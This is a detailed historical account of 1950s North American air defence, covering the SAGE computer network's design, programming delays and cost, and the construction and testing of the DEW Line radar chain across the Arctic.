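The solution is t = 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes. The meeting point is 120 km east and 160 km north of the base, and the fighter reaches it by flying 200 km on a heading of 37 degrees. If the pilot headed for where the bomber was at takeoff and never corrected his course, he would be about 57 km from the bomber after 12 minutes.

A report one minute old puts this bomber 13 km from its true position. If the fighter takes off three minutes late, the meeting point moves about 25 km south, closer to whatever the bomber is attacking. The bomber could also turn, so the computer had to keep repeating the calculation and sending new instructions. If the bomber is faster than the fighter, the equation may have no solution.

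The example assumes that the fighter can change direction instantly. According to Les Earnest, an engineer who worked on weapons control at Lincoln, the first version of SAGE's guidance program made the same assumption. At 1,000 km/h, a fighter banked at 45 degrees flies a circle with a radius of nearly 8 km and needs about 45 seconds to turn through a right angle. Such a wide, slow turn matters when the pilot has to approach the bomber from the side. Programmers later added the turning radius to the calculation.

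Controllers first passed the headings, speeds and altitudes to pilots by voice radio. A digital radio link later sent them to a cockpit display. Earnest recalled that the contractors for the transmitter and the receiver had agreed on how many bits each instruction would contain, but nobody had specified which end of the number came first. They had chosen opposite orders, and one of them had to redesign its equipment.

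BOMARC, the Air Force's long-range antiaircraft missile, received similar instructions. It rose vertically on a rocket, switched to a ramjet engine and flew at high altitude under SAGE's direction. Near the target, the computer signaled it to turn on its radar, find the bomber below and dive. Earnest's team had to show that equipment failures could not launch a BOMARC, and they found a fault in the telephone connection. Each launch site had a main line, a backup and a device that switched between them. If both lines failed, the device amplified the noise on the backup into a stream of random bits. One engineer calculated that this stream would produce a firing command in a little over two minutes.

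A launch also required valid commands for direction, speed and altitude within a set time, which made an accidental flight very unlikely. Without them, the missile would rise to its firing position and then shut down. Earnest said that this happened to a real missile two weeks after he published the analysis. The hazard came from combining the main line with a backup, which the designers had added for reliability. The repair was simple, a circuit that shut the connection down when the backup failed too.

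Earnest also said that SAGE could not launch a weapon without people. A weapons director had to pick the target, and an intercept director had to send the fighter or missile. The historian Paul Edwards, speaking at the same event, added that the designers had considered automatic launch.

### The Army's objection

SAGE was an Air Force system, but the Army controlled the antiaircraft guns and short-range Nike missiles around cities and bases. In late 1955 the joint command for continental air defense began planning for SAGE to assign targets to individual Army batteries. Lieutenant General Stanley Mickelsen, who commanded the batteries, refused to accept this, McMullen recounts in *The Birth of SAGE*. Mickelsen argued that jamming or a break in communications could leave the batteries without orders, and that crews controlling their own fire could switch targets almost instantly. General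 Earle Partridge, who headed the joint command, replied that two separate systems would waste weapons and money. Fighter crews also wanted central control because they believed Army gunners would shoot at anything in the air.

In June 1956 Defense Secretary Wilson gave each side part of what it wanted. SAGE would control every weapon, but its orders would go through Missile Master, the Army's own computerized control system. Engineers then had to connect two systems that nobody had designed to work together. SAGE sent data at 1,300 bits per second and Missile Master at 750, so the connection needed a converter, a shared message format and new software. At the end of 1957 the engineers had not tested it.

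### The AN/FSQ-7

IBM built the AN/FSQ-7, the computer for the direction centers. Each one weighed 250 tons, filled a whole floor and had a 3,000-kilowatt power supply. MIT Lincoln Laboratory says it had 49,000 vacuum tubes, while Everett and colleagues say almost 60,000. Vacuum tubes did the job of transistors but were far larger and hotter, and they burned out. Lincoln's engineers had considered transistors but decided they were not ready.

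The computer kept the data it was working on in magnetic core memory, a grid of tiny rings that wires could magnetize in one direction to store a 0 and in the other to store a 1. The first machines could hold 8,192 words of 32 bits each, or 32 kilobytes. The air defense program contained 75,000 instructions of one word each, so it was about nine times the size of core memory. The computer kept the program on magnetic drums, which held almost 150,000 words in all, and copied sections into core memory as it needed them.

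The computer ran about 75,000 instructions per second, or roughly 1.1 million in a 15-second cycle. Divided among the 400 aircraft in the specification, that was about 2,800 instructions per aircraft, if none went to displays or messages. To save time, the designers had the machine process the east-west and north-south coordinates of a position in a single operation. Everett and colleagues say this doubled its speed on such work. Earnest thought the design made little sense overall, because most of the computing did not involve coordinates.

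The center could not stop for repairs, so each AN/FSQ-7 had two complete computers. One ran the air defense while technicians tested or repaired the other. The active machine copied changes in the air picture to the standby several times a minute, so the standby could take over within seconds without having to find every aircraft again. ADC had first wanted three linked computers at each site, but settled for two after Lincoln warned that the switching equipment would delay the program by at least a year. McMullen reports that the pair cost an estimated $11.8 million, compared with $6.3 million for a single machine.

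According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, both machines were down at the same time for 0.043 percent of the time, or less than four hours a year. Most of that reliability came from doubling the equipment. Whirlwind, the earlier MIT computer, was down 2.2 percent of the time when programmers were running it around the clock in 1955. Two such machines failing independently would both be down for 0.022 × 0.022, or about 0.048 percent of the time. The 0.043 percent figure covers only the computers. A direction center could still lose its radars, its telephone lines or the building itself while its computer was working. Earnest said that MIT had recommended putting the centers underground, but Pentagon officials chose surface blockhouses to save money.

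### From Whirlwind to the Lexington prototype

Whirlwind had survived largely because air defense needed it. Jay Forrester's group at MIT had designed it for a Navy flight simulator, so it had to respond to a pilot's controls as he moved them. Other computers of the time did scientific calculations, which had no such deadline. Whirlwind's speed made it expensive. Edwards puts its cost at about $5 million, when most other computer projects cost $100,000 to $500,000. The Navy was losing interest, and officials had proposed cutting the budget by about 90 percent when the Soviet atomic test gave Forrester a new customer.

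In September 1950 an aircraft flew past a radar at Hanscom Field, northwest of Boston. A device that John Harrington had developed at an Air Force laboratory turned the radar signal into digital code and sent it over a telephone line to the Whirlwind computer in Cambridge, where the result appeared on a screen. Whirlwind then had just five words of working memory, and the test showed only that the data could reach a computer and be displayed in time. In April 1951 Whirlwind directed an aircraft to an interception for the first time, according to the chronology in *The SAGE Air Defense System* (Jacobs, 1986), a memoir by one of SAGE's engineering managers.

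These results encouraged the Air Force to spend freely. In February 1952, Jacobs writes, Air Force Secretary Finletter promised MIT whatever funding it required. The Air Force's chief scientist had estimated in November 1950 that a laboratory for the work would need about 100 people and $2 million a year, but Lincoln Laboratory grew to about 1,800 people and a budget of more than $20 million a year.

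Whirlwind was still too unreliable for a national defense system. It stored data as electric charges in special tubes, which failed every two hours on average. Forrester had been looking for an alternative since 1947, and in 1949 he saw an advertisement for a magnetic material that suited the design he had in mind. His student William Papian built a memory of four magnetic cores in October 1950. Lincoln's engineers then switched from metal to ferrite, a magnetic ceramic that responded at least ten times faster, and wired the first full bank into Whirlwind on 8 August 1953. The computer's speed doubled, and the average time between memory failures rose to two weeks. Memory maintenance fell from four hours a day to two hours a week.

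A month later the Cape Cod System was ready. Lincoln's engineers had connected Whirlwind to a long-range radar at South Truro, near the tip of Cape Cod, and to smaller gap-filler and height-finding radars. The system could track 48 aircraft and direct 10 interceptions at once. Lincoln's staff tested it two afternoons a week from October 1953 to June 1954 and reported that it could start tracks, follow them and identify aircraft. In a separate experiment, Whirlwind steered a B-26 to its target by sending commands directly to the plane's autopilot.

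In May 1953, before the Cape Cod System was complete, the Air Force dropped the University of Michigan system that ADC had preferred. Partridge, then in charge of Air Force research, told ADC that this was "for reasons which will not be enumerated here". According to Schaffel, one reason was that Lincoln had threatened to withdraw completely unless the Air Force committed itself to Lincoln's system alone. IBM, which Forrester's team had chosen over Remington Rand and Raytheon, received its first production contract in February 1954, more than a year before it installed the prototype.

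Later Cape Cod trials used larger raids. In eight tests between November 1955 and January 1956, 50 B-29 bombers flew toward Boston and 62 fighters went up to meet them. Only 24 fighters intercepted a bomber, so even if each reached a different one, more than half of the bombers got through. After engineers improved the tracking and guidance, tests in 1957 produced an interception rate of almost 100 percent, as long as the number of interceptions stayed within the computer's capacity. A real attacker could try to exceed that capacity.

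The full prototype, the Experimental SAGE Subsector, had its center at Lincoln Laboratory's new site in Lexington, Massachusetts. In 1955 a single-computer version of the AN/FSQ-7 replaced Whirlwind there. Engineers and programmers now had a machine much like the ones IBM would deliver to the Air Force, but they all had to share it.

### The late program

In the spring of 1955 Lincoln agreed to write two master programs, one for direction centers and one for the combat centers that would supervise them. Programmers would then adapt them to each site's geography, radars and weapons. Wong recalled an estimate of only 200 experienced programmers in the whole industry, about 25 of them at RAND. The Air Force hired RAND to help. By December RAND had 500 people in its SAGE programming division, and within another year it had 1,000, more than in the rest of RAND. The division became a separate company,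 the System Development Corporation, at the end of 1956.

Most of the new staff had to learn programming on the job. They wrote in the machine's own instruction codes, with one instruction on each punched card. Wong described the specifications as vague and incomplete, and because they were also secret, programmers had trouble getting them. The programmers competed for time on the Lexington computer with engineers testing equipment, Air Force crews in training and officials visiting for demonstrations. Anyone who wanted to watch a program run had to come between midnight and dawn.

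In June 1956 Lincoln admitted that it was nearly a year behind on the master program, which it had promised for 24 August 1956 and now expected on 1 July 1957. McMullen attributes the delay to shortages of time on the prototype and of qualified programmers. These shortages were hard to fix quickly because new programmers needed both training and time on the prototype. The Air Force sent RAND an AN/FSQ-7 of its own, but it did not reach Santa Monica until late 1957.

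Since the program had to work at Lexington before anyone could install it elsewhere, the first direction center, at McGuire Air Force Base in New Jersey, slipped from July 1957 to July 1958. McMullen's history makes it possible to compare this delay with the others:

| Schedule adopted | First center | Last center | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1954 | January 1957 | January 1961 | Original plan |
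| March 1955 | March 1957 | November 1960 | Fewer, larger sectors |
| December 1955 | July 1957 | March 1962 | Budget limits and late equipment at radar sites |
| December 1956 | July 1958 | March 1962 | Late master program |
| January 1957 | July 1958 | September 1962 | Reluctance to pay for computers that needed more memory |
| November 1957 | July 1958 | September 1963 | Construction freeze and slower computer production |

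The late program delayed the first center by a year but did not change the planned completion date, because the Air Force intended to speed up production of the computers. The date for the last center slipped by almost three years between the March 1955 and November 1957 plans, mainly because of decisions about money.

### Building before testing

In late 1954 some members of the ADC staff suggested completing the first five sectors and one combat center, then testing them for a reasonable period before buying the rest of the system. ADC rejected the idea in its March 1955 plan because the delay would leave too little time to install the full network. It said it needed the whole system quickly to meet the threat of supersonic Soviet bombers.

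Equipment problems strengthened the case for waiting. Burroughs had expected the simpler, experimental version of the AN/FST-2 to need 800 vacuum tubes. By the end of 1955 it needed 3,300, and Burroughs had delivered none of the four sets due that year. In 1956 Lincoln found that the AN/FSQ-7's core memory was too small. The early computers could follow about 100 aircraft at once, though the specification called for 400. IBM began work on a memory eight times larger, which the Air Force would have to fit into machines it had already bought.

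In August 1956 the Air Force asked for a schedule that would hold computer production to a minimum until the first group of centers was working at full capacity. Partridge wanted faster production and threatened to take the matter to the Joint Chiefs. Lincoln, IBM and Burroughs also preferred the faster schedule, although IBM and Burroughs had an interest in continuing production. Western Electric, which managed construction, favored the slower one, and RAND would accept either. The Air Force approved the faster schedule on 4 December and replaced it five weeks later with a compromise. Partridge argued that even a SAGE with reduced capacity was far better than plotting by hand. He was probably right about an attack of moderate size, but a raid of several hundred bombers would have exceeded the capacity of the early computers.

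The Defense Department then stopped advertising for construction bids from July to November 1957 while it reviewed all military building. The freeze delayed three direction centers and 30 equipment buildings at radar stations.

At McGuire, programmers had to make new software, new hardware and new operating procedures work together for the first time. Wong, who led one of the teams, recalled that the site had about 70 programmers, and that they blamed the hardware for each fault while the engineers blamed the software. IBM paid its engineers bonuses for finding solutions, and after one of them won $15,000, the engineers offered to share future awards with programmers who helped. The next center needed 40 programmers, and later ones needed about 15.

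The McGuire center began operating as the New York sector on 26 June 1958. The Boston sector followed on 11 September. On 1 January 1959 the Syracuse sector and its combat center completed the first group of three sectors under common supervision. The first center opened almost a year after July 1957, when the National Security Council had expected the Soviet threat to become serious.

The crews needed time to adjust as well. In the older control rooms, several people would discuss a track before deciding what to do. SAGE supplied information too quickly for that. RAND analysts found that experienced crews soon tried to work around the central computer, out of habit and confusion rather than hostility. Schaffel reports that the analysts advised teaching the crews more about how the program worked and why it still needed people.

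### What SAGE cost

Estimates of SAGE's cost usually range from $8 billion to $12 billion. Edwards, who called the total hard to calculate, put it at $4 billion to $12 billion in dollars of about 1960. IBM gives a total of about $8 billion, including its computers, but does not break down the rest.

In January 1954 ADC expected a complete system of 46 direction centers to cost only $1.128 billion, about a seventh of the $8 billion figure. At $11.8 million a pair, the computers would have taken nearly half of the estimate. The Air Force later reduced the number of centers, so the higher totals must reflect large cost increases, a broader definition of SAGE, or both. A broader definition could include the radars, the telephone service, years of programming and perhaps the weapons. Without a breakdown, the $8 billion to $12 billion range is a rough figure for the whole network, not the price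 of the computer centers.

Accounts of IBM's share also conflict. Edwards says IBM received about $500 million for 56 computers, or roughly $9 million each. IBM's history puts the price at $30 million each, which would total $1.68 billion. The 1954 estimate of $11.8 million for a pair, or just under $6 million per machine, is much closer to Edwards's figure. Even if $30 million was the price of a pair, the total would be $840 million, still well above Edwards's. Depending on the account, the computers made up between about 6 and 21 percent of an $8 billion system.

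Running costs are easier to trace. In early 1956 the Air Force told Congress that telephone service for the finished network might cost $200 million a year or more, which shocked members of the House Appropriations Committee. Their staff accused the Air Force of being lax about seeking lower rates. An Air Force general replied that federal law put another agency in charge of negotiating them. AT&T had already asked regulators to approve a discount for large customers, which it thought would save SAGE $14 million a year. In 1957, after the regulators agreed, the Air Force lowered its estimate to $148 million. The discount explains only about a quarter of that reduction, and by the end of the year the Air Force was also planning for fewer sectors. At $148 million a year, eight years of telephone service would have cost more than the 1954 estimate for the whole system of centers.

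MIT Lincoln Laboratory says that SAGE cost more than the Manhattan Project, which had spent about $2 billion by the end of 1945. American consumer prices rose by almost two-thirds between 1945 and 1960, so the Manhattan Project cost about $3.3 billion in 1960 dollars. Estimates of $8 billion to $12 billion for SAGE are roughly two and a half to three and a half times that amount, or four to six times without the adjustment for inflation. Edwards's lowest estimate is only about 1.2 times the adjusted amount. The direction centers alone, as ADC priced them in 1954, would have cost well under half as much as the Manhattan Project.

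## Building the DEW Line, 1953 to 1961

SAGE could direct fighters only toward aircraft that a radar had already found, and most of its radars were in the United States and southern Canada. The DEW Line was meant to find bombers hours earlier. Its crews had to notice an aircraft crossing the Arctic coast, check whether it was friendly, and send a message south. They controlled no weapons and did not follow the aircraft to its target.

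### Stations, radars and alarms

The line ran about 3,000 miles (4,800 km) from Cape Lisburne in Alaska to Cape Dyer on Baffin Island, with a station roughly every 50 miles. Ray (1965), in *A History of the DEW Line 1946-1964*, the official study by the ADC Historical Division, describes three types of station:

| Station | Number | Radar equipment | Civilian crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6 | FPS-19 search radar, FPS-23 receiver | 45 to 50 |
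| Auxiliary | 23 | FPS-19 search radar, FPS-23 receiver | 16 to 18 |
| Intermediate | 28 | FPS-23 transmitter | 4 or 5 |

The 29 main and auxiliary stations stood about 100 miles apart, with an intermediate station in the middle of each of the 28 gaps.

The FPS-19 covered high and medium altitudes. Its rotating antenna had two back-to-back reflectors, one for a high beam and one for a low beam, and it could detect aircraft up to 160 nautical miles (about 300 km) away. Like any ground radar, it could not detect aircraft below the horizon. According to *Distant Early Warning Line Radars* (Naka and Ward, 2000), an account by Lincoln Laboratory engineers, an aircraft midway between two search radars could pass undetected below about 2,000 feet (600 m) over rough ground and 4,000 feet (1,200 m) over smooth ground.

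Lincoln's engineers designed the FPS-23 to close this gap. A transmitter at the intermediate station sent a continuous beam to receivers at the stations on either side. An aircraft flying through the beam scattered some of it toward a receiver, and because the aircraft was moving, the scattered signal had a slightly different frequency from the direct one. For an aircraft flying straight at the line, the difference is:

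f = (v / λ) × y × (1/d₁ + 1/d₂)

Here v is the aircraft's speed, λ is the wavelength, y is the aircraft's distance from the line between the stations, and d₁ and d₂ are its distances from the transmitter and the receiver. For a wavelength of 0.6 m and a bomber flying at 500 mph (about 224 m per second), 5 miles from the line and midway between stations 50 miles apart, the formula gives about 146 cycles per second. A goose flying at 40 mph in the same place gives about 12, so a filter that blocks low frequencies can remove its signal. The difference is zero for both when they are exactly on the line, so the engineers angled the antennas away from it.

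The FPS-23 was supposed to detect aircraft as low as 200 feet over land and 50 feet over water, but in trials from 1958 it missed many low-flying aircraft and raised many false alarms.

Both radars had automatic alarms, which greatly reduced the number of people the line needed. According to Naka and Ward, a standard radar station had a staff of several hundred, including ten to fifteen who watched screens. At 200 people each, the 29 search radar stations alone would have needed 5,800. Ray puts the authorized strength of the whole line at about 800 civilians and 36 officers, or roughly 15 people per station. The Summer Study had hoped for ten.

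The alarm also answered Admiral Radford's worry that people watching empty skies would stop noticing things. Naka's version for the search radar, the Radalarm, averaged the echoes from about 100 pulses as the beam swept past each direction. A strong enough signal pushed the needle of a meter against an electrical contact and rang a bell. If the engineers set the threshold too low, random noise would keep ringing the bell, and if they set it too high, the radar would miss bombers. The first model made this many decisions a day:

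100 directions × 6 distance bands × 2 rotations per minute × 1,440 minutes = 1,728,000

The engineers wanted no more than one false alarm a day, so the chance of a false alarm on each decision had to be about 1 in 1.7 million. At that setting, the radar had a 90 percent chance of detecting a B-29 on a single sweep at about 70 nautical miles. The required chance of detection was at least 99.9 percent by the time the aircraft crossed the line. If sweeps are independent, three at 90 percent are enough, because 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999.

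These figures suited a propeller-driven bomber. Each distance band was 2.5 nautical miles deep, the distance an aircraft flying at 300 knots travels in the 30 seconds between sweeps. A jet flying at 500 mph covers about 3.6 nautical miles in that time and could cross a band between sweeps. Lincoln's engineers later widened each band by setting three narrower ones side by side, so that the radar would scan a faster aircraft at least once as it crossed.

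### Sending the warning south

Magnetic disturbances in the Arctic could black out ordinary long-distance radio for long periods, so Western Electric used two newer methods that sent signals beyond the horizon by scattering them off the atmosphere. Neighboring stations exchanged messages by scattering ultra-high-frequency signals off the troposphere, the lowest layer. Main stations scattered lower-frequency signals off the ionosphere, a much higher layer, to reach relay centers up to 1,200 miles away. The stations needed powerful transmitters and large antennas because little of the energy reached the receiver.

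Before sending a warning, staff at a main station compared the track with the flight plans of aircraft using the polar route. They accepted an aircraft as friendly if it was within one hour and 100 miles of its plan and met other conditions, such as radioing its position. They were supposed to send their report south within five minutes. American and Canadian planners also considered giving pilots sealed envelopes describing a maneuver to perform as they approached the line, but the Joint Chiefs rejected the idea in May 1957 as too complicated and costly.

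### Four hours of warning, or less than three

Ray places the line about 2,000 miles (3,200 km) north of the American border. A jet bomber flying at 500 mph (800 km/h) would take four hours to cover that distance, so the line would give roughly four hours' warning before the bomber reached the border. *Burglar Alarm* (1956), Air & Space Forces Magazine's report from a press tour of the construction sites, gives the distance as roughly 1,500 miles, which would mean three hours' warning.

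Both figures are reasonable for different parts of the border. The line lay near the 69th parallel, about 1,400 miles north of Montana, and the bomber would take about 2.8 hours to fly that distance. Detroit was about 1,850 miles from the line, or 3.7 hours away. Edmonton, in western Canada, would have had only a little over two hours. Detecting the bomber 70 nautical miles north of the line would add about ten minutes to each figure, and reporting it could take away up to five.

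President Truman's 1952 order had called for three to six hours of warning, but only propeller-driven bombers were slow enough to allow six. In 1954 a joint committee of the two air forces set a minimum of two hours. The line could provide two hours at the western border against bombers flying at up to 700 mph, but not against the supersonic bombers that planners expected next.

### The trial stations

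The Air Force took up the project in December 1952 and gave Lincoln until 30 April 1953 to deliver ten radar sets, because ice kept ships from reaching northern Alaska except in summer. With less than five months, the engineers had no time to design a new radar, so they modified an existing set that Raytheon made near the laboratory and that came in crates people could carry. One part was so sensitive to vibration that people walking past could disturb it, so the engineers put it in a separate insulated box on shock mounts.

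Two of the sets went to farmland near Streator, Illinois, where Western Electric tested equipment and trained crews. The crews connected a radar to the same power supply as the heating and ventilation compressors, so starting a compressor set off false alarms. They reported that the radar did not work. They connected the Arctic radars correctly.

Western Electric built the main trial at Barter Island on the north coast of Alaska. *Participation in DEW Line Project* (Cheever, 1995), a memoir by the engineer responsible for the buildings, describes seven stations, one of them just across the border in the Yukon. Canada had allowed construction there on condition that the United States pay for it and the two countries set up a joint study group on air defense. The ships arrived on 1 August 1953, and crews unloaded them in 72 hours without a break. Only one of more than 15,000 items was missing,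 and it turned up in November. The builders finished by the middle of that month, six weeks early.

Cheever recalled that when technicians first switched on the search radar, it picked up an aircraft that approached from the north and then turned back. He was sure it was Russian, but he offered no evidence beyond its course.

The Air Force tested the stations for eight months, which let the builders change the design before they had to build 57 of them. For example, they replaced the trial buildings with wooden ones because metal structures caused radio interference.

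### The agreement with Canada

Three-quarters of the line would be in Canada, and Canadian officials worried about the cost and about having so many Americans in territory where their own government had few people. In January 1955 the cabinet accepted a proposal to let the Americans build the line while Canada prepared to take a larger part in running it. Ralph Campney, the defense minister, argued that construction would soon be over and that a continuing Canadian presence mattered more.

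*The Distant Early Warning (DEW) Line Coordinating Committee* (Lackenbauer and Farish, 2019) reproduces most of the agreement of 5 May 1955. The United States paid for construction and operation. Canada kept title to the land, shared in choosing the sites, and could inspect the work. Canadian law applied, and contractors had to give preference to Canadian workers. The Americans had to hand over any maps and scientific data they gathered. Canada could take over any station on reasonable notice. The two governments agreed to operate the line for ten years unless both wanted a shorter period.

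Historians disagree about whether such arrangements weakened or strengthened Canadian sovereignty. The terms gave Canada strong legal rights, but Americans held most of the positions of authority at first. Each of the four Canadian main stations had six military officers, only one of them Canadian. After George Pearkes, by then the defense minister, visited the line in 1958, Canada asked for more of the positions. ADC saw no advantage in the change and tried to prevent it, but from February 1959 Canadians filled five of seven positions at each station and commanded the sectors, under a right to take control that Canada had secured in 1955.

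### Two short summers

In December 1954, the Air Force contracted Western Electric to handle the full line, from design to testing, and agreed to pay the company's costs plus a fixed fee. The deadline was 31 July 1957, which left two summers for shipping heavy cargo.

Much of the eastern Arctic had no accurate maps. Survey teams studied more than 80,000 aerial photographs, and at some remote places crews camped in midwinter to test whether radio signals could reach the next site. The first builders then arrived by ski-plane or snow tractor and cleared a small airstrip, usually on a frozen lake. Small transport planes brought a tractor, which crews used to clear a 6,000-foot strip for the Air Force's largest cargo planes. The main work could begin once those planes had brought 20-ton tractors.

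Most of the cargo came by sea between July and September. In 1955, 126 ships took part, despite the worst ice on record along part of the route. Ray counts 127,000 tons by sea that year, about 50,000 by air, 8,000 by river barge and 4,000 on tractor-drawn sleds. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives slightly lower figures. Another 167,000 tons arrived in 1956.

The DEWLine Chronicles' *DEWLine Construction Statistics* lists Western Electric's cargo figures for the 32-month project: 281,600 tons by naval convoy, 140,400 by air, 20,300 by barge and 17,600 by sled, for a total of 459,900 tons. Aircraft carried almost a third of the cargo, and eight stations without sea access depended on them entirely. Commercial airlines alone made 45,000 flights, averaging less than three tons of cargo each.

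Ray records 25 deaths in aircraft accidents, 15 in 1955 and 10 in 1956. Cheever remembered 15 or 20. Ray's figure is probably more reliable, because he wrote less than ten years after the work ended and gave a count for each year.

The crews assembled the stations from modules, which were plywood rooms about 28 feet long built from prefabricated panels. They joined the modules end to end in "trains". An auxiliary station usually had about 25 modules, a main station about 50, and an intermediate station five. The trains stood on piles or gravel so that their heat would not melt the frozen ground and make the buildings sink. Piles also let blowing snow pass underneath. Heat from the generators and electronics kept the rooms warm even when it was −70°F (−57°C) outside.

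According to Western Electric, about 7,500 people were in the Arctic at the busiest time. *At&t Up North*, a letter in American Heritage from the superintendent of construction, gives a summer peak of 3,600 for the three main contractors and about half as many through the winter. The higher figure may include military crews and the technicians who installed the electronics.

### Handing over an unfinished warning system

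The DEWLine Chronicles quote Western Electric's statement that it turned over a complete system on 31 July 1957, two years and eight months after the decision to build. *Space Heritage*, a short official history by Waters, gives the same date for full operation. Ray, however, writes that the line was ready enough to transfer, and that the Air Force took formal possession on 13 August, but had postponed some of its tests until 1958, partly because the landlines to the air defense headquarters in Colorado Springs were incomplete. Cheever adds that construction in eastern Canada continued for another six weeks.

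At first, most of the line's messages reached Colorado Springs garbled. Sixteen companies handled parts of the route and did not coordinate their work. The connection from Barter Island to Anchorage was so bad that staff sent no operational messages over it in the last months of 1957. During that first winter, Time's *NORAD* described how the president could order SAC's bombers to go ahead within five minutes of a warning from the line, but nobody could have counted on that with communications so poor. The Air Force later improved communications by adding equipment and making one AT&T center responsible for monitoring the whole route.

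### Why construction was fast

Several choices saved time. Lincoln adapted an existing radar, and the trial stations exposed problems before Western Electric ordered equipment for the whole line. In late 1954, the company redesigned the buildings while its survey teams were still choosing sites. Each purchased item had a code for its type and destination, so crews could unload a ship quickly and take the cargo straight where it was needed. The stations were similar enough for factories to make standard parts, and three groups of contractors could work in different parts of the Arctic at once.

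A delay at one DEW Line station did not stop work at the next. SAGE allowed less parallel work because no direction center could open until the master program was ready.

Officials also accepted risks and costs that might have slowed another project. Naka and Ward recall that formal procurement rules were much looser than they later became, and they doubt that a later government would have approved the radars on such a "slender promise of success". Western Electric's cost-plus contract let it spend more to save time without losing money.

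The rush to build the line limited its performance. Naka and Ward called the coverage of the first modified radar "uncomfortably marginal" for stations 100 nautical miles apart, especially against jets. Bell Telephone Laboratories improved the coverage with a new antenna. In 1956, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the builders were adding protection against jamming only where it would not delay construction. It also predicted demands for expensive changes soon after the line was finished, because engineers had designed the equipment for use against the jet bombers the Soviets already had.

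### What the line cost

Western Electric issued 47,137 purchase orders worth $148.8 million in the United States and 66,295 worth $198.2 million in Canada. Canadian suppliers received 57 percent of the $347 million total. In June 1956, Air & Space Forces Magazine forecast that the line would cost at least $400 million to build. After the line opened, Time put the cost of the Arctic portion at $600 million.

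The three figures probably measure different things. The first covers what Western Electric bought, and probably leaves out some of the military ships, aircraft and personnel that moved the cargo. The second was a minimum, forecast before construction was finished. The third may include transport, testing and the trial stations, but *Time* did not break it down. The full cost was therefore probably more than $400 million and perhaps close to $600 million.

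At $600 million, the DEW Line cost more than the Summer Study had expected for a longer line, which was less than $400 million. It was still a small part of the air defense budget. It would have taken 3 percent of the $20 billion continental defense program, although the Canadian historian James Eayrs, whom Lackenbauer and Farish quote, wrote that most of that money would go to Arctic early warning.

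### Inuit communities

The 1955 agreement described the Inuit as "in a primitive state of social development" and called for protecting them from disease and disruption to hunting. Canadian officials were also wary of hiring many of them. At a meeting in February 1955, Graham Rowley of the northern affairs department proposed hiring only as many Inuit for construction as could stay on after the line opened, to avoid leaving people without work when the builders went home.

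The government could not keep communities separate from such a large project. Planners did not consult the Inuvialuit, the Inuit of the western Canadian Arctic, before construction began along the Yukon coast. Many families moved close to the stations, where the men might find work. In 1956 the Canadian government sent J. D. Ferguson, a social scientist, to Cambridge Bay, where he found that residents had begun to treat the contractors as the local authority. The contractors were distributing water, delivering mail and offering casual jobs, according to Farish and Lackenbauer's chapter in Bocking and Martin's *Ice Blink*. Their superintendent told Ferguson that he did not want to get involved in community politics.

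After construction, an average of nearly 100 Inuit worked on the line. Others had received some training but no lasting job. Lackenbauer and Farish conclude that military projects increased dependence on wages and southern goods and encouraged people to settle permanently. Other government programs encouraged the same changes, so it is hard to say how much the DEW Line contributed. The builders also left waste and contaminated soil that took later governments decades to clean up.

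### The Mid-Canada Line

A radar line can show where bombers cross it but not where they go next. Canada built the Mid-Canada Line along the 55th parallel, almost 1,000 miles south of the DEW Line, partly to find bombers again after they crossed the first line. A bomber flying at 500 mph could change course in the nearly two hours it would take to fly between the lines. Once it crossed the second line, it would be less than an hour from the western American border.

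The Canadian government designed and paid for the Mid-Canada Line, partly to show that it was not leaving continental defense to the Americans. The line used Canadian equipment that worked on the same principle as the FPS-23, but its transmitting and receiving antennas pointed straight at each other. Lincoln's engineers thought this arrangement would detect too many birds and changed it for the DEW Line. The Mid-Canada Line was relatively cheap, and its builders aimed to have it working in 1957.

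### The ocean flanks

Soviet crews could also try to fly around the ends of the DEW Line, so the Navy watched the oceans with radar ships and aircraft. The Air Force and the Navy preferred a route through Iceland to Britain, but ADC objected that Soviet aircraft could repeatedly approach a line there to cause false alarms and exhaust the defenders. The Joint Chiefs approved both that route and one from Newfoundland toward the Azores. The Navy began patrolling the Azores route first, on 1 July 1956, and a year later it had four ship positions and four aircraft positions in operation.

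In the Pacific, Navy ships and aircraft patrolled between Midway Island and Alaska. On 1 April 1959, the Air Force extended the radar chain by opening six stations in the Aleutian area, so the Navy could end its patrols at Umnak Island instead of continuing east to Kodiak. Many of the naval aircraft had a search radar that could not automatically separate moving targets from other echoes, which made low-flying bombers harder to pick out against the sea.

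The Greenland stations took longer. Denmark agreed to them in March 1958, and construction began in July. The Air Force put four stations across the island, an average of 163 miles apart, two of them on the ice cap. They used the FPS-30, a newer Lincoln design with a longer range than the FPS-19. Neither Greenland nor the Aleutians had FPS-23s, because planners thought the terrain made low-level approaches unlikely.

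The Greenland stations opened on 1 August 1961, four years after the main line. The Navy then moved its Atlantic patrols to the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and the warning system stretched from Midway to Scotland.

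## Tests against bombers, 1956 to 1962

No Soviet bomber ever attacked the DEW Line or SAGE, so the evidence on how well they worked comes from tests with friendly aircraft. The results depended heavily on how high the test crews flew and whether they jammed the radars.

### Project Red Sea

In 1958 the Air Force tested the 13-station section of the DEW Line between Cambridge Bay and Hall Beach in the Canadian Arctic. In Project Red Sea, B-52 bombers and KC-97 tankers made 73 flights across the line at altitudes between 2,000 and 45,000 feet (600 to 13,700 m). According to Ray's Air Defense Command history, the FPS-19 search radars detected all 73. Station crews reported 72 of the flights to the rear, and the American and Canadian command centers received 71 of the reports.

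Catching all 73 flights does not prove that the radars were perfect, because a line that missed 4 percent of aircraft would still have about a 5 percent chance of doing so (0.96⁷³ ≈ 0.05). Confirming the designers' target of a miss rate no higher than 0.1 percent would have taken thousands of flights. The known gap in the search radars' coverage was also at or below the bottom of the altitude range.

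Some console operators reported none of the aircraft on their screens. Operators at neighboring stations compensated, since as many as four search radars could detect a high-flying aircraft at once. Fewer stations would have detected a low-flying bomber, so a careless operator could have done more harm.

The FPS-23, the radar meant to catch low-flying aircraft, did much worse. It detected 79 percent of 49 known crossings, and operators did not report all of those detections to the main stations.

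### Alarms that crews ignored

During the test the FPS-19s produced 9,750 alarms, of which only 14 percent, or about 1,400, were genuine. Lincoln's engineers had aimed for one false alarm a day, but they had allowed only for random noise. Echoes from clouds and drifting ice also caused false alarms, as did electronic interference.

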